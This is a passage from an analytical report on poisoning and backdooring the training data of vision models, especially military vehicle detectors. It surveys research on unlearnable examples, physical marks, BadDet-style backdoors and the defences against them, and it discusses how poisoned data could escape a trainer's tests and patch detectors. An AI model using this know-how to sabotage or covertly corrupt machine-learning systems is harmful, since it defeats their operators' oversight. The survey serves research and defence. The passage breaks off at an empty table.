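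The smallest share in the experiment, 8% of the lights, is about nine times the 0.9% of images staged by the invented army with vehicle type T. In town B, 0.9% of the lights would be a third of one light. The result is more encouraging for the attacker when counted by place, because the network learned the false rule from three places, each filmed about a thousand times. Three staged positions might supply a similar number of frames if they were overflown often enough, though the opponent's developers could remove some of the near-identical ones.

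A simulator also makes the attacker's work easier, because it draws the billboard in the same colours each time and the cue never gets dirty or breaks down. Two later studies compared simulated attacks with real ones. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) used 1,120 photographs of 20 people to test face paint meant to defeat face recognition. The simulation overestimated how well the patterns would work but generally ranked them in the right order. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used traffic cones to trigger errors in a lane-detection model. With real cones on closed roads, the attack succeeded in 57% of 100 images, a lower rate than in simulation. Adding computer-generated rain, blur or obstructions reduced the rate to between 45% and 49%. Real billboards would probably also have done less damage than the simulated ones.

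### From pixel noise to paint

Billboards are large and bright, whereas pixel noise is usually limited to 8 brightness steps, about 3% of the full range. An army cannot simply paint noise that faint on a vehicle.

A change in light alone would alter the image far more than the painted pattern does. Suppose a camera records brightness in proportion to the light it receives, and a painted square appears 8 steps brighter than the mid-grey armour around it. When a cloud halves the light, the difference shrinks to 4 steps, while the armour darkens by about 64 steps until the camera adjusts its exposure. Mud, dust and glare have similar effects, which vary across the vehicle.

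Printing an image and photographing the page can destroy faint noise. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered images, photographed the pages with a phone and cropped the pictures out again. This process sometimes preserved the noise and sometimes destroyed it. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the test with a colour laser printer and noise of 2 to 16 steps. Noise made in the usual way did not survive printing, and the classifier recognized the photographed images correctly. Noise optimized using the classifier's outputs for the photographs did survive, and in many cases it reduced accuracy to zero.

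So faint physical noise can work when the attacker can tune it to a particular printer and camera. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machines that read marks on voting papers, two of the classifiers were very susceptible to noise of 16 steps after printing and scanning, and two others partly resisted it. The dots a printer uses to imitate grey, misalignment in the scanner and shifts in brightness can all destroy the signal, according to the study. Both experiments used flat paper at a fixed distance and attacked finished models. An army doesn't have the opponent's camera to tune against, and its vehicles are neither flat nor at a fixed distance.

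Distance determines how many pixels the vehicle fills. A tank hull is roughly 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide. In an overhead image with 0.3 metres to a pixel, typical of a good commercial satellite, it covers about 23 by 12 pixels, or some 270, compared with 1,024 in a whole CIFAR-10 image. Stripes much narrower than 0.3 metres blend into an even tone at that resolution, and even stripes of exactly 0.3 metres disappear if each pixel covers half of a light stripe and half of a dark one. A drone flying low records far more detail, but if it doubles its distance, the vehicle fills only a quarter as many pixels and the fine parts of the pattern merge.

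Viewing angle is another difficulty. Noise that covers a whole digital image stays in roughly the same place in the frame, but a pattern wrapped around a vehicle's hull looks different from each side, and a drone may film the left side one day and the roof the next. Paint also can't reproduce every colour in a computer-generated pattern. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a defence-oriented study of patterns that hide people from detectors, criticises many existing designs for using colours that are hard to make with real pigments and textiles. Its own patterns use a fixed palette and resemble ordinary woodland, urban or desert camouflage.

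### One mark for a whole class

These obstacles rule out sample-wise noise, since nobody can repaint a vehicle for each frame. Class-wise noise, which resembles a shared paint scheme, is closer to something an army could do. It also needs less precision, since even a random pattern works if it always appears with the same label and the network can pick it up. A mark coarse enough to survive blurring is easier for the network to pick up than fine noise.

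Huang and colleagues ran several relevant tests, all of them digital. In one, they trained ResNet-18 with an automatic augmentation method that varies contrast, brightness, sharpness and rotation and covers parts of the picture, which roughly approximates changing light and angle. With sample-wise noise on every CIFAR-10 image, this raised accuracy from about 20% to 42.70%. With class-wise noise, which adds the same mark to every image in a class, accuracy rose only to 22.89%. Blending pairs of training images gave 58.51% with sample-wise noise and 17.63% with class-wise noise, so the shared mark was harder to counteract with both methods.

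Their small-patch test, which places a patch of class-wise noise at a random spot in each picture, is even closer to the case of a vehicle. The table also shows results for larger patches and, in its last column, results with the same automatic augmentation.

| Size of patch in a 32 by 32 image | Share of the image | Accuracy, routine training | Accuracy, stronger augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
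| 8 by 8 | 6% | 87.23% | 90.66% |
| 16 by 16 | 25% | 19.19% | 36.69% |
| 24 by 24 | 56% | 26.42% | 50.60% |
| 32 by 32 | 100% | 16.42% | 22.89% |

The tank in the satellite image covers about 270 pixels, close to the size of the 16-by-16 patch that was enough to ruin the model. But that patch filled a quarter of the picture, whereas the tank fills less than 0.03% of a million-pixel frame. If the opponent's developers train a classifier on close crops around each vehicle, the conditions are more like those of the test. The 24-by-24 patch did less harm than the smaller one, and Huang and colleagues suspect that a small patch is less likely to be distorted by augmentation.

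Paint can be bolder than this noise, and another test by Huang and colleagues suggests that the difference matters a good deal when only some images carry the mark. They added the class-wise noise of a wrong class to unaltered test photographs and counted how often the network gave the wrong label, which is the digital equivalent of swapping the billboards. With error-minimizing or random noise, at least 80% of the training images had to carry noise before the swap worked about three-quarters of the time. Error-maximizing noise worked more often than that with only 20% of the images altered.

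Billboards at 8% of the lights lowered accuracy by 21 points. This result cannot be compared directly with the faint-noise experiment because the two differ in too many ways, including that the traffic-light network had only three classes and had already trained in another town. Still, a network can detect a billboard more easily than faint noise, which has to compete with the picture it is added to. An army that did not hide its mark might therefore need to alter a smaller share of the images than the tests with faint noise suggest. However, the people labelling the images can also see such a mark.

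### Objects that people wore

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested how well networks learn visible marks from photographs of real objects rather than simulated ones. They photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without seven kinds of object: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and earrings. They labelled the photographs showing one of these objects with a single wrong name, mixed them with ordinary photographs and fine-tuned face-recognition networks on the result. They intended the networks to give that name to anyone wearing the object.

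When a quarter of the training images carried the object, the attack on VGG16, a standard network, succeeded at least 98% of the time for every object except the earrings, which reached 69%. Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the test photographs had little effect on the attack's success with the larger objects, even where it noticeably lowered the network's ordinary accuracy. In a smaller test with nine kinds of everyday object and a yellow smiley sticker, the attack's success rate passed 90% once a tenth of the images carried the sticker. Networks can evidently learn to use a real object as a cue from photographs taken in varied light.

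Position mattered more than design. Earrings edited onto the middle of the face worked 99% of the time, while a bandana's success rate fell from 98% to 72% when it was moved off the face. Wenger and colleagues explain that a face-recognition network relies mainly on the face and makes little use of its edges. By the same reasoning, a mark on a vehicle's hull would probably work better than one on the ground beside it. But the billboards worked even though they stood beside the traffic lights, perhaps because the classifier received the whole camera image and had to find the light in it.

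The models still recognized people without the object, so none of this amounts to denial. For six of the seven objects, VGG16 kept 98% to 100% accuracy on ordinary photographs. For the earrings, accuracy was 92% on VGG16 and only 63% on another network, DenseNet. This is probably because the network could barely detect the earrings, so a quarter of the training set was effectively ordinary faces with the wrong name. An attacker who can't change the labels can't cause this kind of damage.

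The attack is much harder when the labels are correct. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, photographed another ten volunteers and tested a simple version in which nobody edits the photographs or the names attached to them. One person wears sunglasses in 5% or 10% of their own training photographs. The test is whether the network then mistakes a second person wearing sunglasses for the first.

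The network never made this mistake in four of the five pairs of people. In the fifth, it made the mistake 35% of the time with sunglasses in 5% of that person's training photographs and 81.5% of the time with sunglasses in 10%, but it had already done so 26% of the time with no sunglasses in them. Dao and colleagues attributed this to the first person's eyeglasses, which looked similar. Their attack succeeded reliably, between 85% and 100% of the time, only when they added noise of up to 16 steps to the training images, and even then the network's accuracy on ordinary faces stayed above 99%.

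This is the closest real-camera test to *Bait and Switch*, and at a similar share the result was almost the opposite. One explanation is that the face network already performed very well and gained nothing from a new cue, while the traffic-light network was failing in town B and had plenty to learn. The billboards also gave each of the three classes its own picture, whereas only one person wore the sunglasses. The simulator may also explain some of the difference. If the first explanation is right, marking a few vehicles of one type would be unlikely to mislead an opponent whose pretrained model already recognizes that type reasonably well.

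Type T carries the mark in 90% of its images, and neither experiment used a similar share. Networks fail on a class when all its images carry digital noise, and the worn-object tests make it plausible that a physical mark could do the same if enough of the class carried it. But Dao and colleagues tested shares no higher than 10%, and they tested whether the mark misled the network when somebody else wore it. They did not test whether the network still recognized the first person without it.

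### No physical test of unlearnable examples so far

Nobody appears to have published a physical test of unlearnable examples in 2025 or 2026. Four searches of research preprints found none, though they would have missed unpublished military trials. The August 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues also lists no physical method for making images unlearnable.

Researchers regularly film people in patterned clothes to test the patterns against already-trained detectors, so the difficulty of filming them can't be the reason. For *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), five volunteers walked in front of an ordinary and a thermal camera at distances of 2 to 15 metres. The researchers filmed them from all sides and took 5,220 pairs of images from 116 videos. A test of unlearnability would also need footage like this for training, with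 the mark on the objects, and more footage of the same objects without it.

*Unadversarial Examples* (2020), an older paper, comes closest to a physical version of error-minimizing noise. It describes printed patches that make an object easier to recognize by lowering a classifier's loss on the correct label. One patch, taped to a toy racing car, raised the share of poses that a pretrained ResNet-18 classified correctly in phone photographs from 22% to 83%. Patches for a toy warplane, a coffee pot and a carton of eggnog raised accuracy by 16 to 22 percentage points. A loss-lowering pattern can therefore still work when it is printed on an inkjet printer and photographed under household lighting from different angles. The experiment tested a finished classifier with the patch on, whereas denial depends on how a network trained on patched objects performs once the patch is removed.

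## Poisoned images in the training of a military vehicle detector

In September 2025, Liezenga and colleagues published a test of poisoned images on detectors that had to find military vehicles. None of the networks in the earlier experiments had to do this, and most were classifiers. The team built a dataset of 1,456 photographs from public online sources, called MilCivVeh, with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. The vehicles are fairly large in the frame and mostly seen from ground level, so they are easier to detect than a tank seen from a drone.

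The researchers used a version of BadDet, an existing method for planting backdoors in detectors. They blended a small patch into the top left corner of some of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They then fine-tuned two pretrained YOLO detectors, YOLOv3 (2018) and YOLOv10 (2024). If the backdoor worked, the detector would report a military truck whenever the patch was in view.

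### How far the scores fell

The researchers measured general performance by the F1 score on clean test images. F1 combines precision, the share of the detector's reports that are correct, with recall, the share of the vehicles that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a detector finds 80 of 100 vehicles and raises 10 false alarms, its precision is 89% (80/90), its recall is 80%, and its F1 score is 84%. A vehicle reported under the wrong class lowers both precision and recall, because it counts as a false alarm for the reported class and a miss for the true class.

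The attack success rate in the table is the share of patched test images in which the detector wrongly reported a military truck. Each range covers nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels across.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | F1 on clean test images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | 94.2% | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0% | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1% | 35.0–52.2% |
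| YOLOv10 | none | 94.9% | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2% | 5.2–10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1% | 17.3–39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7% | 37.1–49.5% |

With 20% of its training images poisoned, YOLOv10 lost between 3 and 7 points. The loss reached 18 to 30 points only when 40% were poisoned. The Ukrainian detector finds 70% of its targets, so its F1 score cannot exceed 82% even if it never raises a false alarm. YOLOv10 stayed above 82% with 20% of its images poisoned and close to it with 30%, though on much easier pictures.

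The drop in F1 probably overstates how much the poisoning would hurt an opponent targeting armour. Every false label was "military truck", so the typical new error would be to classify a tank or a civilian car as a military truck. A drone sent to hit military vehicles would still attack the tank, and it might also attack the car.

Liezenga and colleagues doubt that the attack is practical. It requires poisoning a large share of the training data. The results also vary erratically with patch size, so an attacker would have to find good settings by trial and error, presumably without access to the opponent's training process. They still conclude, cautiously, that such attacks could threaten military detectors, because even a 17% success rate could cause problems in operational use.

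### The part played by false labels

The patch may have had little to do with the errors. In many cases, the detectors misclassified vehicles as trucks at least as frequently in clean images as in images with the patch. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels taught the detectors to associate ordinary features of the other classes with trucks.

A well-made backdoor leaves general performance almost intact. *ODPure* (2026) describes one that makes objects disappear from a detector's output when the attacker's mark is present. Its success rate reached 96.5% on one model, while mean average precision fell only from 72.0% to 71.6%. This standard score reflects missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes. By comparison, the TNO attack was a poor backdoor, and its main effect was closer to availability poisoning.

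But the damage seems to have come from the false labels, and an army that can only stage scenes cannot assign labels. Without them, the attack would consist of a patch in the corner of correctly labelled pictures of all three classes. The patch would not help the model tell the classes apart, so there is little reason to expect it to do much harm. Decoys could produce some false labels, but a decoy good enough to fool a labeller looks like a tank, so labelling it as one would teach the detector little that is false about real tanks.

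The figures also do not set an upper limit on what poisoning could do to a detector, because the researchers were trying to plant a backdoor and did not optimize their images to lower the F1 score. Gradient Canceling, which aims at general damage, lowered an image classifier's accuracy by almost 14 points with only 3% of poisoned images added. The TNO study also did not test poisoned shares below 20%. A share of 0.9%, as in the invented example of vehicle type T, would be 13 of MilCivVeh's 1,456 images.

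### Correctly labelled images and a detector

Liezenga and colleagues expect a much greater risk if somebody adapts clean-label methods to detectors, because some of these methods need fewer poisoned images when used against classifiers and are harder to spot by eye. A digital version of unlearnable noise for detectors already existed. In *UnSeg*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to make error-minimizing noise for any chosen object in a picture, without knowing how someone training a model would label that object. The noise changes brightness by up to 8 steps on the object and up to 2 steps elsewhere.

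The noise was designed against image segmentation, in which a model marks the exact pixels that belong to each object, but it was also tested on a detector called DINO. When DINO was trained on altered images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, its average precision on unaltered images fell from 48.7% to 6.1%. The drop was largest on large objects, from 62.9% to 2.4%. On small objects the score fell from 31.1% to 9.3%, which is still low enough to make the detector useless. COCO counts an object as small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels, and a tank in a commercial satellite image is well below that size.

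The method also worked on overhead imagery. Sun and colleagues trained RSPrompter, a model that outlines objects in aerial and satellite pictures, on an altered version of WHU, a set of building images. They report that its mean average precision dropped by 60%, which probably means 60 percentage points, since they use the percent sign that way elsewhere.

All of these results depend on altering the whole training set. When Sun and colleagues mixed altered and unaltered images, they found the same pattern as in the classifier experiments. They scored a segmentation model by how well its outlines overlapped the true ones. The model scored 76.2% with no images altered and 72.4% with 80% altered, slightly above the 71.5% of a model trained on only the unaltered 20%. With 20% altered, it scored 76.1%, the same as a model trained on only the unaltered 80%.

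The researchers then altered only five of the 20 object classes in the Pascal VOC collection. This corresponds to an army that controls every picture of its own vehicles and no other pictures.

| Class | Score after ordinary training | Score after altering the five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 80.9% | 30.5% |
| Bicycle | 35.6% | 16.4% |
| Bird | 84.4% | 58.6% |
| Boat | 65.8% | 19.1% |
| Bottle | 74.7% | 40.4% |

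In the CIFAR-10 tests, altering every bird picture left classifiers able to recognize almost no birds. Here the model still outlined birds fairly well. Sun and colleagues link this to birds' simple shapes and textures. Denying a single class therefore seems harder when the model has to locate the object as well as name it, although one test with one kind of noise is weak evidence.

They also found that random class-wise noise, the kind most like a paint scheme, ruined some CIFAR-10 classifiers but lowered the segmentation scores by only 10% to 20%, which is a worse result for an army hoping to poison an opponent's model.

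Research on satellite imagery has focused more on backdoors. geoLab's *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)*, at William & Mary, an American university, has studied attacks and defences since 2019. Its stated concern is models that track strategic assets for national security. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes the group's experiments as backdoor attacks on classifiers of land use and road quality, and concludes that the threat is serious. Those experiments measured what happens when the attacker's mark is present, so they don't show how far an attacker could lower a satellite model's overall performance.

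### When testing would expose the damage

Liezenga and colleagues chose a backdoor partly because they expect extensive testing to expose a detector that fails on a whole class even when no patch is present.

Whether the trainer notices the poisoning depends on where the test images come from. A network that has learned a shortcut can score almost perfectly on held-out images with the same noise, so a trainer who splits one altered collection into training and test images will believe the model works, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

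Liezenga and colleagues note that correct labels on the test images would have exposed the TNO attack, because its labels were false. Staged scenes have true labels, so this check would miss them, and the trainer needs test pictures of scenes that the attacker did not arrange.

A damaged model can score higher on type T than an undamaged one. Suppose the trainer sets aside a random fifth of the 500 images of T for testing, about 90 staged and 10 ordinary. A model that recognizes every staged T but only 40% of the ordinary ones gets 94 out of 100 right. The undamaged model in the invented example scored 90%, so the attack would seem to have improved the model. A trainer who checked the ordinary images separately would see 4 correct answers out of 10, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

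The attacker loses this cover when its images are a minority. If it staged a fifth of the images of a class, four-fifths of the test images would be ordinary, and testing would reveal almost the full extent of a serious general failure. Liezenga and colleagues are therefore generally right about attacks on a whole model, because an army cannot stage most of the collection. Their objection is much weaker for a rare vehicle type that the opponent has hardly ever filmed in ordinary circumstances.

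Even then the protection is temporary. To benefit from the shortcut, the army has to send out vehicles without the mark, since the model recognizes the marked ones. The opponent's drones will film these unmarked vehicles. Some may escape notice, but when a human operator sees one on the video that the detector missed, that frame can be used as a new test image. Avengers Labs continually receives new frames, so a Ukrainian developer could rebuild the test set from recent footage. The attack would then have delayed the opponent by the time it took to collect and label that footage and retrain the model on it.

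A trainer can also look for a shortcut without any clean footage. Zhu and colleagues propose fitting a linear model or a two-layer network to the training set and suspecting poison if the model classifies more than about 70% of the images correctly, because such simple models cannot reach that score on ordinary photographs like those in CIFAR-10. Their second test brightens or darkens every picture by half the full range. This destroys most of what a network normally uses to recognize objects, but networks still scored between 91% and 100% on the altered images.

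Both tests assume that most of the collection is altered. With 0.9% altered, the simple model's overall score would hardly change, so the trainer would have to check each class separately. Military footage may also contain innocent shortcuts, such as a type of vehicle that appears only in snow, and these could cause a false alarm.

### How easily a trainer can find a patch

*SAGE* (2026) notes that checking the labels does not expose clean-label poison. Looking at the images can still reveal a mark if it is large enough to survive being photographed. Liezenga and colleagues assume that nobody will look through all of a very large collection, but programs can do much of the searching.

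Van Etten (2022) wrote *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* for In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies. He took ten patches that other researchers had designed to hide people or aircraft from detectors, pasted them digitally into satellite images and trained a detector to find the patches themselves. The detector's F1 score was 99.9%.

He then made 24 patches to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone footage, where the vehicles were small and the height and angle varied. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's average F1 score from 55% to 38%. A patch detector trained on ten of them averaged 68% across all 24, so the patches were about 24% easier to detect than the unpatched vehicles had been. Larger and more opaque patches hid the vehicles better but were also easier to detect. An army that wants a network to learn its mark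 faces a similar trade-off, because making the mark easier to learn probably makes it easier to find.

Two black-and-white patches almost went undetected, with patch-detection scores of 13% and 12%. Van Etten suspects that they differed too much from the patches in the training set. A detector trained on known designs may therefore miss new ones.

Liezenga and colleagues built AutoDetect to avoid that dependence. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. They trained it on ordinary COCO photographs, so it tends to rebuild ordinary scenes well and strange patterns badly. AutoDetect measures the rebuilding error in every 25-by-25-pixel square and flags the image if the largest error is far outside the normal range. They needed only 99 clean images to set that range for MilCivVeh.

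On MilCivVeh, AutoDetect had an area under the curve of 0.941 for the patch used in the attack, meaning that it scored a random patched image as more suspicious than a random clean one about 94% of the time. A high-contrast chessboard was easier to detect, and a picture of a banana with a white border was harder.

AutoDetect performed poorly on small patches. On COCO, its standard version did no better than chance with patches of 10 by 10 pixels. Liezenga and colleagues question whether patches that small can poison a model at all. But in their attack, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate of any size against YOLOv10 at a 30% poisoning rate, though false labels may also explain that result.

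The researchers added all their patches digitally, and they say it is unclear whether AutoDetect would find physical ones. Vehicles at the front also carry nets, cages and recognition signs, and a program trained on everyday photographs might flag any of these as unusual.

Individual false alarms matter less if the trainer sorts the flagged images by label. On VOC2007, another set of everyday photographs, AutoDetect classified 95% of images correctly as clean or patched. If it were that accurate on both the staged and the ordinary images in the invented set of 50,000, it would flag about 2,900 images, only one in seven of them staged. But it would flag 86% of the images of T and about 5% of the images of every other vehicle.

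## Trainers who start from pretrained models and clean their data

A trainer who suspects that images are poisoned may still be able to use them by cleaning them or by training in a way that gives the added noise less influence. Unless stated otherwise, the researchers in the tests below altered every CIFAR-10 training image and measured accuracy on unaltered test images.

Huang and colleagues tried the simplest responses in 2021. Of their four kinds of augmentation, blending pairs of training images recovered the most accuracy, 58.51% against sample-wise noise, and none helped much against class-wise noise. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image, made no difference.

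### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training, in which the network trains on the most damaging small change the program can find for each image, did much better. Its formula is

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ρ

The limit ρ on the search for δ is usually 8/255. A network that relies on a faint pattern does badly in this kind of training, because the search can erase the pattern.

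If the trainer's limit on changes to each image is at least as large as the attacker's, the search for the worst-case change can subtract the attacker's noise and restore the original photograph. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the loss on that photograph, so the network can't make it low without fitting the photograph too.

Huang and colleagues got about 85% accuracy from adversarial training on images that all carried error-minimizing noise of 8/255. They counted this as a partial success for the noise, since ordinary training on clean images gives 94.95%. But adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Cai and colleagues used it and measured 84.99% with no noise and 84.80% with error-minimizing noise, so nearly all of the ten-point loss came from the training method. Huang and colleagues lowered accuracy to 79% only by tripling the noise to 24/255 while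 the trainer's limit stayed at 8/255.

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, designed noise to survive adversarial training. They added a third search to the two that make error-minimizing noise:

min over θ of E[ min over δᵤ of max over δₐ of L(f′(x + δᵤ + δₐ), y) ]

The attacker's noise, δᵤ, has to keep the loss low even after the trainer has added the most damaging change, δₐ. By the argument above, this can work only if the attacker's limit is larger than the trainer's. An early version failed under routine cropping and flipping, so Fu and colleagues made the noise lower the average loss over many random transformations of each image. They report that this noise protects data against adversarial training where older kinds fail.

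A trainer could respond by raising ρ, but Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training has trouble converging at 16/255 even on small images. An attacker who can make larger changes therefore has the advantage here.

### Cleaning the images

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) proposed two much simpler steps, JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale. JPEG represents each small block of a picture as a sum of wave patterns and rounds their strengths, most coarsely for the finest patterns, so faint, fine noise often rounds to zero. Greyscale conversion replaces a pixel's three colour values with one weighted sum, commonly 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. If the noise raises red by 8 steps and lowers green by 4, the sum changes by less than a tenth of a step, so the conversion removes the noise.

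Compression has to be harsh to counter the poisoning when a network is trained from scratch. Cai and colleagues combined it with a blurring filter. At a mild JPEG quality of 90, a network trained on images with error-minimizing noise reached only 25.48% accuracy. At quality 10 it reached 81.93%, almost the same as the 82.24% from clean images treated the same way. The treatment lowered accuracy by about 12 points compared with training on untreated clean images.

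Purification with a variational autoencoder is less wasteful. Yu and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 and found that tightly limiting the size of the autoencoder's compressed code suppresses the noise more than the picture. Their version, D-VAE, also learns a pattern for each class that captures the part of the noise correlated with the label, so the trainer can subtract it.

Orthogonal projection, a 2023 method from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, relies on the ability of a linear model to sort most kinds of noise by class. The trainer fits a linear model to the altered images, then removes the component of each image that lies along the model's weights. AN-SDA, a countermeasure from Zhu and colleagues, combines strong augmentation with adversarial noise made by a simple network.

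The table shows Cai and colleagues' results for these methods and for CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a piece of one training image into another. Linearly separable noise is hand-made noise from Da Yu and colleagues, and FUSE is Cai and colleagues' own noise.

| Noise on every image | No response | CutMix | Adversarial training | D-VAE | AN-SDA | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
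| None | 94.66% | 95.50% | 84.99% | 93.29% | 92.76% | 90.16% |
| Error-minimizing | 10.16% | 26.19% | 84.80% | 91.42% | 88.01% | 65.17% |
| Linearly separable | 13.54% | 20.89% | 84.59% | 91.20% | 64.34% | 87.99% |
| Autoregressive | 11.75% | 18.02% | 83.17% | 91.77% | 80.20% | 13.03% |
| Single pixel (OPS) | 15.56% | 76.40% | 11.08% | 88.95% | 78.83% | 87.94% |
| FUSE | 9.41% | 13.09% | 10.80% | 12.23% | 25.07% | 10.50% |

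After D-VAE cleaning, models trained on images with any of the four older kinds of noise come within about 4 points of the result on clean images. Orthogonal projection does nothing against autoregressive noise, which a linear model cannot separate by class. Adversarial training is also ineffective against OPS, probably because OPS changes its one pixel by far more than 8 steps.

### Slowing the shortcut and filtering by speed

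In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) traced how the shortcut takes over in a single-layer classifier with 12 inputs and 10 outputs, small enough to plot the path of its weights during training. With noise on every example, the weights first moved towards the best solution and then drifted away from it.

Staged training is meant to prolong that early period. The trainer watches for signs that the network is fitting the noise, then slows or stops updates to the early layers, which handle edges and textures and tend to be where the shortcut forms. Li and colleagues ran a simpler test of the same idea by freezing one group of layers at a time in a pretrained network. For several kinds of noise, accuracy rose when they froze either of the first two groups and fell when they froze the later ones.

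Iterative filtering finds altered images in a mixed collection by how quickly a network learns them. The trainer briefly trains a network and marks as suspect the images it already classifies correctly, because networks usually learn the noise before the objects. The trainer then separates the suspects from the rest and repeats the process, so each round sorts the images more accurately.

Deleting suspect images helps the trainer little when the noise is faint. It helps more when the images are harmful, or when almost all of one class has been altered and the trainer needs to know that. Deletion may also remove unaltered images that are easy to classify, such as a tank in the middle of an empty snowfield.

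### Noise made for one task

The trainer may also use the images for tasks the attacker did not prepare for. Ye and colleagues trained one network on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes, to do four tasks at once: classify the scene, find key points, estimate depth and divide the picture into regions. Error-minimizing noise and two other kinds of noise did little harm. Ye and colleagues explain that the tasks conflict, so a change that lowers the loss for one may not lower it for the others.

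This matters for an army because an opponent can use the same footage to train a model that outlines vehicles or estimates their distance. However, noise made for one task can sometimes disrupt another. Li and colleagues made noise for CIFAR-10 classification and added it to the Pascal VOC segmentation dataset. The score for aeroplanes fell from 80.9% to 40.0% and for birds from 84.4% to 60.4%, but the score for bicycles rose from 35.6% to 49.0%.

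Ye and colleagues also propose a measure of unlearnability that does not depend on test accuracy. They count the network parameters that still noticeably affect the training loss when changed slightly, then divide the average count for the altered data by the count for clean data. A ratio well below 1 means that the altered data left little for the network to learn. For error-minimizing noise, the ratio was 0.187 with ResNet-18 and 1.573 with a vision transformer. They conclude that unlearnability depends on the model.

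The measure is a poor guide to whether an opponent has a working model. Adversarial training lowered the ratio for error-minimizing noise to 0.120, which would suggest that the data had become even less learnable, yet it also restores accuracy to about 85%. In Cai and colleagues' tests, error-minimizing noise held a vision transformer to 29.68% accuracy, against 72.34% on clean data, despite the high ratio.

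### Starting from a pretrained network

Military developers usually fine-tune a pretrained network, but until recently researchers had mostly tested unlearnable examples on networks trained from scratch. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2026. For fine-tuning, they took the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 from their tests of mixtures and retrained every weight.

| Noise on every image | From scratch | Pretrained | Pretrained, JPEG quality 10 |
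|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% | 73.95% |
| Error-minimizing | 16.42% | 61.82% | 74.46% |
| Robust error-minimizing (Fu and colleagues) | 15.18% | 74.46% | 75.33% |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10.67% | 82.72% | 75.11% |
| Game Unlearnable Examples | 13.25% | 23.17% | 72.88% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 68.08% |

Pretraining alone undid most of the damage from three of the five kinds of noise. To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones step by step, and accuracy fell each time. A pretrained network already has features that distinguish frogs from trucks, so it can learn to classify images by the object about as easily as by the noise. They also found that with error-minimizing noise, the weights of a network trained from scratch barely moved, while those of a pretrained network moved about as far as they do on clean images.

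The protection varies with the task. On CIFAR-100, error-minimizing noise lowered the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.2 points. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it cut accuracy from 90.96% to 37.55%, perhaps because features learned from photographs of objects help less with digits. The effect on drone images of vehicles may fall between the two.

Giving the attacker a pretrained network too was not enough. When Li and colleagues remade error-minimizing noise with an ImageNet-pretrained source model, accuracy was still 59.84%. BAIT changes the goal as well as the network:

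min over δ of E[ L(f(xᵢ + δⱼ), yⱼ) ], where the weights of f minimize E[ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is an image of class i, and δᵢ is the noise pattern for that class. The second expression represents the trainer fitting a network to frogs with the frog pattern and trucks with the truck pattern. The first requires that network to classify a frog with the truck pattern as a truck. The pattern therefore has to outweigh the object features the network has learned, whereas error-minimizing noise only has to indicate the same class as those features.

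The attacker works through the problem in rounds:

1. A copy of the pretrained network takes one training step on images that carry the pattern of their own class.
2. The attacker puts the pattern of a different class on each image and adjusts that pattern until the copy is more likely to give the matching wrong label.
3. The original network takes a training step on images with the improved patterns, and the next round begins.

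The wrong classes get harder over three stages, from the class that the network most easily confuses with the right one, to random classes, to the least similar. Accuracy was 23.68% with only the easiest stage and 14.40% with all three.

BAIT held up against JPEG compression down to quality 20, where accuracy was 27.48%, but at quality 10 accuracy rose to 68.08%. Li and colleagues point out that such compression visibly degrades the pictures, but a trainer who wants a working detector may not care how they look. The training recipe in the test was also fairly weak. It reached 84.10% on clean images, about ten points below what ResNet-18 reaches from scratch. A trainer who got more out of pretraining might resist BAIT better.

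Cai and colleagues tested a stronger pretrained network, CLIP, and trained only its last block and the layer that pools its output, so the noise could affect fewer of its weights. Accuracy was 90.52% after training on clean images, 90.19% with error-minimizing noise and 86.24% with FUSE. CLIP had scored 79.21% before this training, so training on even the most damaging images they tried raised its accuracy by 7 points.

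### Filtering out the fine detail

A low-pass filter keeps an image's broad, smooth variations, called low frequencies, and removes its fine detail, called high frequencies. Cai and colleagues suspected that most unlearnable noise is in the fine detail, and tested this by filtering the altered images before training ResNet-18 on them. Their comparison includes noise from *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), which has a mathematical guarantee.

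| Noise on every image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, filtered | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
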